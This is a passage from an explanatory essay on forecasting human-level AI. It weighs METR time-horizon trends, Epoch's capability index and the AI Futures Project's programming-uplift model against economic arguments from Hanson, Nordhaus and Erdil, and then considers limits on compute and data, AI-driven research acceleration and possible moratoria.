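where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is *h*/4^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1 and a tenth of it if *β* is 0.6.

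A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. When the AI succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

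### How fast the horizon is growing

METR originally found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times for both collections.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
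| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 197 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. Progress since 2024 has been faster on both sets of tasks, but the exact rate depends on which tasks METR includes. With the new tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 minutes, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours, which makes the line between them steeper.

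The figures for the best models are the least certain. Of the 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, and it used estimates for the others. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

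*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The new set of tasks includes much longer ones and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

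One statistical criticism makes the earlier growth look less impressive. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results without assuming that every tenfold increase in length makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models passed through this easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of less than four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. But growth didn't slow afterwards. The horizon doubled three times, from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours to a working week, in no more than about a year, although METR changed its tasks in between.

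### What length would count as human-level?

If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, the table shows when it would reach three longer targets, at the latest rate and at the original one.

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| A 40-year career | Early 2030 | Spring 2033 |

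Choosing a career rather than a month as the target length delays the date by less than three years at the faster rate, even though a career is 480 times as long. This makes the forecast look more robust than it is, because the forecast assumes that some length is enough. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project used to think that AI could take over a company's programming when its 80% horizon reached three years. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change, which rests only on his judgement, brings the date forward by about six months at the four-month doubling time he was using.

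METR denies that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs. Its tasks suit a new hire or a freelancer, since they require no knowledge of earlier conversations or of how a firm does things. The tax accountant's last five tasks depend on knowing a client for years, so they can't be placed on this scale. METR's tasks are also "cleaner" than ordinary work, which usually involves other people and has no automatic score. AI does worse on messier tasks, and its results are substantially lower when people judge the whole of its work than when an automatic test scores it.

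The measure also can't inform a forecast for 2060. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months for another ten years, it would reach about 200 million working years. Long before then, either the trend will have broken or the measure will have become meaningless.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities because it combines nearly 40 benchmarks (standard tests). Few models take all of them, and a test stops being informative when the best models get almost everything right. Epoch AI solves both problems by estimating the tests' difficulty and the models' ability at the same time. Suppose an old model scores 80% in school maths and 10% in olympiad maths, and a new one takes only the olympiad test and scores 60%. The old model's results show how much harder the olympiad test is, so Epoch AI can place both models on one scale.

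The numbers on that scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and as the website Globaia explains, only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds new results.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that models that don't do this improved by only 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. At 14 points a year, the record would have been about 168 by November. One score isn't enough to establish that the pace has changed, because the margin of error for a leading model is about three points either way.

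Nobody knows what score human-level AI would get, so the index alone can't give a date. Epoch AI calls its own projection of the trend "naive". Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, that no measure of AI has units of equal size. One degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody has shown that one point on the index, or one doubling of the time horizon, is always the same increase in ability. The table shows how different the same models look on the two scales.

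| Model | Released | Index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 5.3 hours |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the time horizon grew sixtyfold, so progress looks steady on the first measure and explosive on the second. Forecasters can still predict next year's score, but Lewis's point means that a claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" is partly a claim about the chosen measure, and that the distance left to human-level AI has no agreed size.

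### Extrapolating the speed of programmers

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally based this forecast on METR's time horizons, but it was unsure what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Looking for a measure with a clearer threshold, it switched its main method in August 2026 to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

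The simplest version of the model, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, the excess of this speed-up over 1 was doubling every five months, and an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. He uses the excess because a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, which gives May 2028 for the automated coder.

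The inputs are easy to dispute. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, in an internal survey in April 2026, gave an average of 4. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Inputs | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2 | May 2029 |
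| Required speed-up of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 10 months | March 2030 |

The doubling time matters most, and estimates of it come largely from asking staff how much AI helps them. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported factor rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Staff may well exaggerate, but that affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration is getting worse. Researchers are starting to get better evidence. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, released in June, to make a program run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Kokotajlo's figures imply a factor of only about 1.2 between those two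 months. One easily scored task isn't enough to test his figures properly, but the result doesn't suggest that he was too optimistic.

The full model adds several complications, including the feedback from AI helping to build better AI. In August, Kokotajlo and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead adjusted its results to reach their own forecasts. They assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible.

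| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The dates in the first column are five months apart and those in the last are 40 years apart, although the three men share a model and had seen the same evidence. Lifland widened his range mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He was forecasting only the automation of programming, the work for which there is the most data. He builds such models for a living and still left a 10% chance that even this would come after 2070, so a forecast of HLMI should have a long tail too.

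### The November revision

Less than three months later, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company using only such AI researchers would do better than one with a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they treat as enough to automate all white-collar work. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave 2030 as his median date for AI at about that level.

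The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November. Lifland and colleagues then estimated the new date in several ways.

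| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July to September 2027 |
| Extending the programming speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July to December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

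The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from one company and some of it from the same staff surveys. The earliest date comes from a small set of simulated futures that the forecasters had considered very unlikely in August, and they still don't know why the model was wrong. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 rather than its estimate of 2. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the measured acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

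Still, the three forecasters were right to change their minds in the direction of the surprise. They had published a probability for an event, and it happened when they thought it very unlikely. It is harder to say how far they should have moved, and a forecast that shifts this much after one report could shift back after another.

### What AI still does badly

As of late 2026, the best AI models are extraordinary at some things and unreliable at others that seem easier. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and that the management professor Ethan Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2 and five other models on real tasks from its own office, none met the standard it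 expects of employees, including the two models at the top of its index.

Judgement is one weak point of current models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tasks that METR added in November. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results fit the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for each success, so it is hard to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

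It is harder to tell how reliable the models are. METR doesn't report the length of task that AI completes 99% of the time, because measuring it accurately would take many more very short tasks. But small error rates matter in a long job. A worker who makes a mistake on 2% of simple steps has only a 36% chance of completing 50 of them without a mistake. People make mistakes too, but they usually notice many of them. A model that often catches its own errors could also do a long job well, which may be how an imperfect model can still finish a week's worth of programming.

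Physical work is missing from most of this evidence. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and the AI Futures Project forecasts AI that is better than experts at cognitive tasks, but HLMI also has to include physical work, such as an electrician's.

### From a measured skill to every skill

Extending any of these trends to full human-level AI requires assuming that once AI reaches some level of the measured skill, it will be at human level in everything else, or soon will be. This is reasonable for an automated coder, since the measured skill is coding. For HLMI, the assumption also has to cover tasks such as an electrician's work and an accountant's dealings with long-standing clients.

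The best argument for it is that new skills have so far followed the old ones. METR looked at other tasks and found similar exponential growth, with longer horizons in some areas and shorter ones in others. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, but exponential growth closes large gaps quickly. A skill whose horizon is 1,000 times shorter than programming's needs ten doublings to reach programming's current level, which takes three years at the current rate for software and six years at the rate METR first measured.

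The weakness in this argument is that METR could look only at areas where somebody had managed to build a test. Developers can train models most easily in those areas, so they are a biased sample of human work. Epoch AI, which used the index, METR's horizons and other measures to check whether progress had sped up, warns that its findings may not extend beyond programming and mathematics. There were no successes in November at designing useful tests of AI, so nobody can calculate a doubling time for that task, and the trend in programming isn't good evidence of whether success is near or far. It could still come soon, since models have gone from failing nearly all of a test to passing most of it within a couple of years, as they did with FrontierMath.

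The data also cannot show where growth will stop. METR finds that an exponential fits its data much better than a straight line does, and it sees no sign of a slowdown. But growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, and METR points out that tiny differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

How much these doubts matter depends on the period considered. If the slowest skills improve as fast as programming has, full human-level AI could arrive in the early 2030s. If the same ten doublings take two years each, it would arrive in the late 2040s. The AI Futures Project's dates would then be badly wrong as forecasts of HLMI, but a forecast for the next two centuries would hardly change. Only a skill that barely improves could delay HLMI beyond 2226.

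## Economic evidence and the case for a later date

Extrapolating from programming gives early dates for human-level AI, but programming is a small part of the economy. Economists who look at the whole economy tend to expect later dates. Robin Hanson's median date is about 2150, William Nordhaus found no sign that machines would transform growth before about 2100, and Ege Erdil's median for the automation of remote work is around 2045.

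### Hanson's date of 2150

Hanson is cautious partly because he was once too optimistic himself. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he recalls reading about impressive new AI programs as a 25-year-old physics student in 1983. He concluded that human-level AI must be near, left for Silicon Valley and spent nine years doing AI research. He now thinks that equally impressive demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950 and that people are bad at judging how much remains to be done. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would take more than 30 years, though he wrote this when GPT-3 was still new.

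He also extrapolated from researchers' estimates of progress in their own areas, as AI Impacts later did. In an informal survey that began in 2012, AI researchers he knew typically said that their subfields had come 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability in the past 20 years. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

The same method gives much earlier dates when other people answer. It gave 36 years for all respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey and 142 years for those who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield. By 2023 the figure had fallen to 19 years.

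Extrapolating the percentages in a straight line is also a problem. The computing power available to AI researchers grew about 1,000-fold in the 20 years before Hanson's survey. His respondents' answers implied a median wait of 372 years, over which computing power would grow by a factor of about 10^56 at the same pace. For comparison, Cotra estimated the computation in all of animal evolution at 10^41 FLOP. If progress depends mainly on computing power, the answers can't be an accurate measure of how far AI still has to go.

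A more likely explanation is that people underrate early progress towards a distant goal. Someone whose savings double every seven years will have only a tenth of their target 23 years before reaching it, even if they started saving a century earlier. This objection would not apply to Hanson's estimate if something other than computing power, such as a shortage of good ideas, were limiting AI progress.

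Hanson also argues that progress comes in many small steps. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that the most-cited papers in any academic field receive only a small fraction of that field's citations, and that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. If a single discovery could produce human-level AI, an average wait of 200 years would still mean a 1 in 200 chance each year. But if it takes thousands of small advances, and researchers are only halfway there after 70 years, they are very unlikely to finish in the next five.

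This is a good argument against a sudden surprise, but it doesn't establish that researchers are only halfway. For that, Hanson relied on people with broad experience of AI, who he said agreed in 2019 that researchers were not close. Many have since changed their minds. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano as writing in March that there were no longer strong quantitative signs against transformative AI coming soon. Small steps can also follow each other quickly, as they have on METR's tasks.

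Hanson's arguments would make the date a century or more later if AI were still progressing as it did before 2012. Since it isn't, they now justify adding decades at most. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026) makes a similar point about caution in general. Schubert says that preferring clear empirical trends to speculation may have favoured late dates five or ten years ago, but he is no longer sure that it does.

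### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asked what economic data should look like if machines were about to take over most work. He defined a singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year.

In his model, people and machines produce everything together. The most important number is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily machines can replace labour. If *σ* is above 1, the owners of machines receive a growing share of income as machines improve. The ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to

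(*K*/*L*)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)

where *K* is the amount of capital, adjusted for improvements in quality, and *L* is the amount of labour. In Nordhaus's main example *σ* is 1.25, so the exponent is 0.2, and growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of all income. Suppose capital starts with 40%. The ratio must then rise from 2:3 to 4:1, which is a sixfold increase, so *K*/*L* must grow by a factor of 6^5, or about 7,800. If it grows by 13% a year, that takes 73 years. With *σ* = 2, it would take only 29.

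Two of Nordhaus's six tests pointed weakly towards a singularity. Capital's share of American income had risen by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and computers, software and other information technology made up a growing part of the capital stock. At those rates, both would need roughly a century to reach the level at which growth takes off. The other four were negative or unclear. Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s, capital wasn't growing faster than output, it was unclear from the data whether *σ* was above 1, and he found no evidence of a surge in productivity missing from official statistics. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* praised the tests as a good standard for later work.

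The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the exercise with 12 indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's list. In July 2026 the lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation. It rated six indicators as neutral, including output and productivity growth, and four as mild evidence. The two it rated as strong evidence were capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of business assets. But the lab compares recent data with each trend's level in 2010, so an indicator can count as strong evidence merely because it has kept rising as it did before. The lab's notes on those two indicators describe a continuing long-term trend, not a sudden change caused by AI.

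Labour's share of income has kept falling slowly. *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947* (Rogelberg, 2026) put it at 53.8% in the United States, the lowest on record. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that it was still at a record low. If capital receives the other 46.2% and its share grows by 0.47 percentage points a year, the rate Nordhaus used, it will reach 80% in about 72 years, around 2098. That is almost exactly the date Nordhaus got from much older data.

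Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) observes that in every standard model of automation, labour's share of income falls towards zero when automation goes far enough. But the share need not fall until machines are already doing much of the work, which limits its use for forecasting human-level AI.

Nordhaus's extrapolation also assumes that *σ* stays the same, whereas machines that could do any job would raise it sharply. His tests would detect a gradual approach to a singularity but give little warning of a sudden one. A commenter on the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted the tests as evidence. Going by economic arguments alone, the commenter would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but would still leave a meaningful chance of one much sooner. Another commenter criticised the tests for relying on fairly little data from a short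 period.

The tests are a reason to move a forecast of explosive growth decades later, perhaps to the end of the century. They should have much less effect on a forecast of what machines can do, since productivity may rise only decades after machines gain new abilities, as it did with electricity.

### Erdil's $20 trillion threshold

Hanson also based an argument on how income is divided. Far more income goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI. He said AI's share was very low and rising very slowly, and that the time to worry would be when it became high. Erdil used a similar measure in 2025 but looked at its growth rate, which gives a much earlier date.

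He first estimated how much money AI would earn if it did all remote work. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and remote work accounts for 46% of that, or $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. He reduced this to $20 trillion because remote jobs make up a smaller share of work in most countries.

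He used Nvidia's sales as a measure of AI's revenue. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use and publishes accounts every quarter, and its customers include big technology companies as well as AI laboratories. If its sales kept growing exponentially, they would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, or about 2032 to 2033.

Erdil thought this was too early, because very fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Nvidia's growth already seemed to be slowing. Since early 2023 its annualized sales had risen by a steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach the threshold.

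Erdil considered centuries too pessimistic and chose a path between the two. When something grows in a straight line, its percentage growth rate halves each time it doubles. Erdil assumed that Nvidia's growth rate would fall by only about 30% with each doubling. The table shows how much this matters if the first doubling takes a year. About seven doublings remained when he wrote, and 5.4 remain at Nvidia's late-2026 sales.

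| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Time for 7 doublings | Time for 5.4 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 5 years |
| 30% | 26 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 127 years | 42 years |

Erdil didn't take his median of about 20 years directly from a formula like this. He said that any reasonable slowdown would push the date back by more than a decade, and that this mattered more than the 30% figure. He gave full automation of remote work a 30% chance within ten years.

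### Revenue since 2025

Nvidia's sales have followed the exponential path so far. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. That is an annual rate of $463 billion, up about $235 billion in a year, which is nearly three times as fast as the straight-line growth that Erdil described. At the same growth rate, sales would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, which is still consistent with the simple extrapolation he made in 2025. If the slowdown he expected began now, the date would be about 2040, based on the table's middle row.

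There may be a small sign of a slowdown in Nvidia's sales growth. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), third-quarter sales rose 20% from the previous quarter, and the company expects about $130 billion in the next. That would be a rise of 12%, or about 59% a year, though a company's own forecast may be cautious.

AI's share of the world economy is therefore no longer rising very slowly. By Erdil's figures, the world produces about $107 trillion a year, and spending on Nvidia's AI chips was about 0.1% of that in 2024. Nvidia's data-centre sales now equal about 0.4%. That share is still tiny, but seven more doublings would take it past 50%, so Hanson's advice to wait until the share is high might leave only a few years to act.

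The AI companies' own revenue has grown faster and much less steadily. Wiblin reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had annualised revenue of $47 billion in May. If its growth in the previous few months had continued, its revenue would have equalled world economic output in early 2028.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed within months. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up about 47% from the second quarter, after growth of about 144% in that quarter. Growth of 47% a quarter is still nearly fivefold a year, but the slowdown shows that a few exceptional months are weak evidence about the next few years. A later Fortune article put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November, roughly unchanged in two months.

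Erdil's threshold is less certain than the trend because it assumes that AI will earn about as much as the people it replaces, and AI may be far cheaper. Wiblin describes a Redwood Research analysis which found that AI completes METR's tasks for around 3% of what a person would cost. At that price, AI doing all the world's remote work would earn only $600 billion a year, not much more than Nvidia's sales today. Erdil expects AI to get more expensive as it takes on longer and messier jobs, so the 3% may not apply to an accountant's work. But if he is even partly wrong, AI might be able to do remote work long before its revenue reaches $20 trillion.

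Nvidia's sales can also overstate AI's progress, because companies buy chips in the hope of future income. Wiblin estimates that big technology companies are spending $600 billion on AI facilities in 2026 and will need about that much revenue each year to earn a good return, far more than AI brings in now.

The slowdown Erdil predicts would delay AI that can do remote work by one or two decades, from the early 2030s to the 2040s. His argument doesn't support a delay of centuries, and the evidence since he wrote makes the shorter end of his range more likely. Full human-level AI would come later than his date if robots take longer to develop than software.

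### When the inputs stop growing so fast

Even if AI companies keep finding customers, they can't keep increasing their computing power at the present rate. Wiblin says that the world's supply of computing power for AI is tripling every year, while the number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only 20% a year. AI companies have made up part of the difference by taking chips and memory that would have gone into phones, games and other computers. By 2030, he expects them to be using a huge fraction of everything that chip factories make, after which their computing power can grow only as fast as the factories' output.

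The shortage already affects prices. Over the past decade, the cost of a given amount of computation fell by about 30% a year. But the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and mid-2026, even though better chips were available.

Spending will reach a limit too. If it doubled every year from $600 billion in 2026, it would pass $10 trillion in about 2030, which Erdil called a generous estimate of what the world might spend on computing in 2045.

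It is harder to say when electricity will become a constraint. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that electricity generation in July 2026 was growing only slightly faster than its historical average, which is far slower than the growth of AI. More efficient chips can make up some of the difference. Nordhaus calculated that the energy needed per computation had fallen about ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, a 1940s computer.

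Data is another limit, because companies have already used much of what people have written. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, Ord points out that another year of books and scientific papers adds little to everything published before. Models can generate their own training data only where a computer can check their attempts. A computer can't check attempts to run a café, for example, so Ord imagines an AI running 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learns to run a profitable one.

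Slower growth of these inputs would lower the yearly chance of success. If every doubling of computing power has a 5% chance of making human-level AI possible, the chance is 7.8% a year while computing power triples annually. If spending stops growing but computation keeps getting 30% cheaper each year, the amount that companies can buy grows by about 43% a year, and the chance drops to 2.6%. Someone who reached the end of 2030 without human-level AI would expect it by about 2039 if the tripling continued, but not until about 2057 if spending stopped growing.

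Algorithms have recently improved about threefold a year, which could make up for some of the lost growth. Erdil doubts that this pace would continue without more computing power. He thinks researchers need large experiments to discover most of the important improvements, and that many of those improvements work only in very large models. If he is right, a shortage of chips would also slow progress in algorithms.

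These limits are a strong reason to give substantial probability to dates after 2040. They don't make human-level AI less likely before 2030, and if anything they concentrate the chance of early success in the next few years. They don't justify a delay of centuries, because people would still be building more factories and power stations.

### Whether AI can speed up its own development

The strongest reply to all these arguments is that AI will soon do AI research. If thousands of automated researchers could find better algorithms quickly, a company might reach human-level AI with the chips it already has. Research that would otherwise take decades would then take only a few years.

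Erdil gives three reasons to doubt it. A researcher's job involves much more than writing code and thinking about results, so automating it may be nearly as hard as automating remote work in general. Researchers also need computing power and data for their experiments, and adding researchers without adding either would soon make them hinder each other. Finally, little is known about how algorithms improve, so a measured rate of improvement may not apply when computing power stops growing. He admits that these arguments aren't very strong. He gives about a 10% chance that, at some point within a decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles.

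A simple formula shows why automating only part of the work has a limited effect. If AI makes a fraction *p* of a project *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose programming takes half of a project's time and experiments take the other half. Making programming eight times as fast makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. To make the whole project ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work.

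Anthropic's experience with Claude in 2026 is the best evidence so far. According to Wiblin, the company reported that Claude wrote 80% of its new code and that each employee was producing eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Claude's success rate on difficult, open-ended programming tasks had risen from 10% to about 75% in nine months.

Its judgement about research was less impressive. Anthropic collected cases in which its researchers thought they had gone in the wrong direction, and its model Claude Mythos suggested a better one 64% of the time. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, it improved on their choice only 20% of the time. Other AI models decided which suggestion was better, so these figures are uncertain.

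More productive researchers haven't always meant faster progress. One AI researcher told Wiblin that some tasks that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, mostly because researchers share so much code. That is roughly a 365-fold gain on those tasks, yet the field's pace of progress stayed about the same over the decade. Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands without a comparable speedup in progress. If ideas keep getting harder to find, researchers may need to keep becoming more productive just to maintain the old pace.

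The evidence for acceleration became stronger in the autumn. In July, Wiblin noted that Anthropic's models had jumped ahead with Mythos and then returned to their old rate of improvement, which suggested that the jump came from training a much larger model. He said it would be a big deal if the next release showed progress speeding up again. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that progress has sped up again. But a doubling is also roughly what one would expect if AI had sped up programming and little else.

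If AI research advances mainly by trying small changes and keeping those that help, current models may be able to do it. But Ord thinks the field has also depended on rare, creative ideas, such as connectionism, the approach of building intelligence from networks of simple units. He said in July that AI hadn't shown it could produce such ideas. He was impressed when AI disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, but he considers inventing a new branch of mathematics a greater achievement than proving a difficult theorem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November weakens his case but doesn't refute it, because a person had posed the question.

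If someone with a late forecast accepts the case for AI self-improvement, they have reason to bring that forecast forward by decades. Even a lasting doubling of the pace of progress would shorten a 20-year wait to ten years. If they already expect human-level AI by 2030, accepting the case would change their forecast by only a year or two.

### Skills that take time to learn

Ord also questions whether an extremely intelligent AI could immediately do every job. He told Wiblin that it might resemble the most brilliant graduate in the world, who would still be applying for entry-level jobs. The graduate lacks the experience of a newspaper editor who has lived through angry reactions to difficult stories, or the head of a large company who may have seen several business cycles. Ord estimates that an AI might need six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job.

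AI has some advantages over the graduate, since thousands of copies could work in different companies and share what they learn. But they can't gain experience of events that haven't happened yet, or read what a tax accountant knows about a client but has never written down.

Experiments suggest that AI is not yet good at running a whole business. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where the company Andon Labs put an AI called Mona in charge. Mona hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of an AI-run shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

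Most new cafés fail under human managers too, and a few years ago it would have been surprising for AI-run businesses to operate at all. Wiblin says models have gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure" at this kind of work. Nobody knows whether they are improving at it faster or slower than at programming.

A need for experience could delay full human-level AI by years, or by as much as two decades for the slowest occupations. This is one reason Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. He defines it as AI that is capable of taking over the world and has at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. His 80% interval runs from about three years to more than 100.

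### Bans, wars and financial crashes

Governments could also decide to delay AI. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for international ways to control the pace of development. Wiblin reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all want the world to be able to coordinate a pause if necessary.

Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence over a pause because a pause ends automatically, while a moratorium stays in force until people decide to lift it. The moratorium might limit what AI can do, how much it can improve in a year, or how much computing power companies can use to automate research. The choice of limit matters for forecasts because a ban on superintelligence could still allow AI that matches people without greatly exceeding them.

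A short moratorium would probably delay human-level AI by less than its length. If companies kept accumulating chips during a ten-year moratorium, or developed their systems up to the permitted limit, they could advance very quickly once it ended. Ord acknowledges this danger but thinks a long moratorium might instead become normal, and that investors would then lose interest. He compares it to human cloning, which most researchers avoid because they think it is wrong, not because laboratories are monitored. A norm that strong could delay human-level AI by decades or even centuries.

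Other proposals would cause much shorter delays. Daniel Kokotajlo discusses his plan for a negotiated slowdown between the United States and China in an interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox. Under this plan, only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

A war could delay AI without anybody intending it. Ord notes that only a handful of companies make the most important equipment for chip factories. This makes a moratorium easier to enforce, but also means a few attacks could stop the production of advanced chips. Existing chips would keep working, and Wiblin says some are still in full use after six to eight years. The delay would probably last years if the engineers and their designs survived, but could last generations if the war destroyed much of industrial civilisation.

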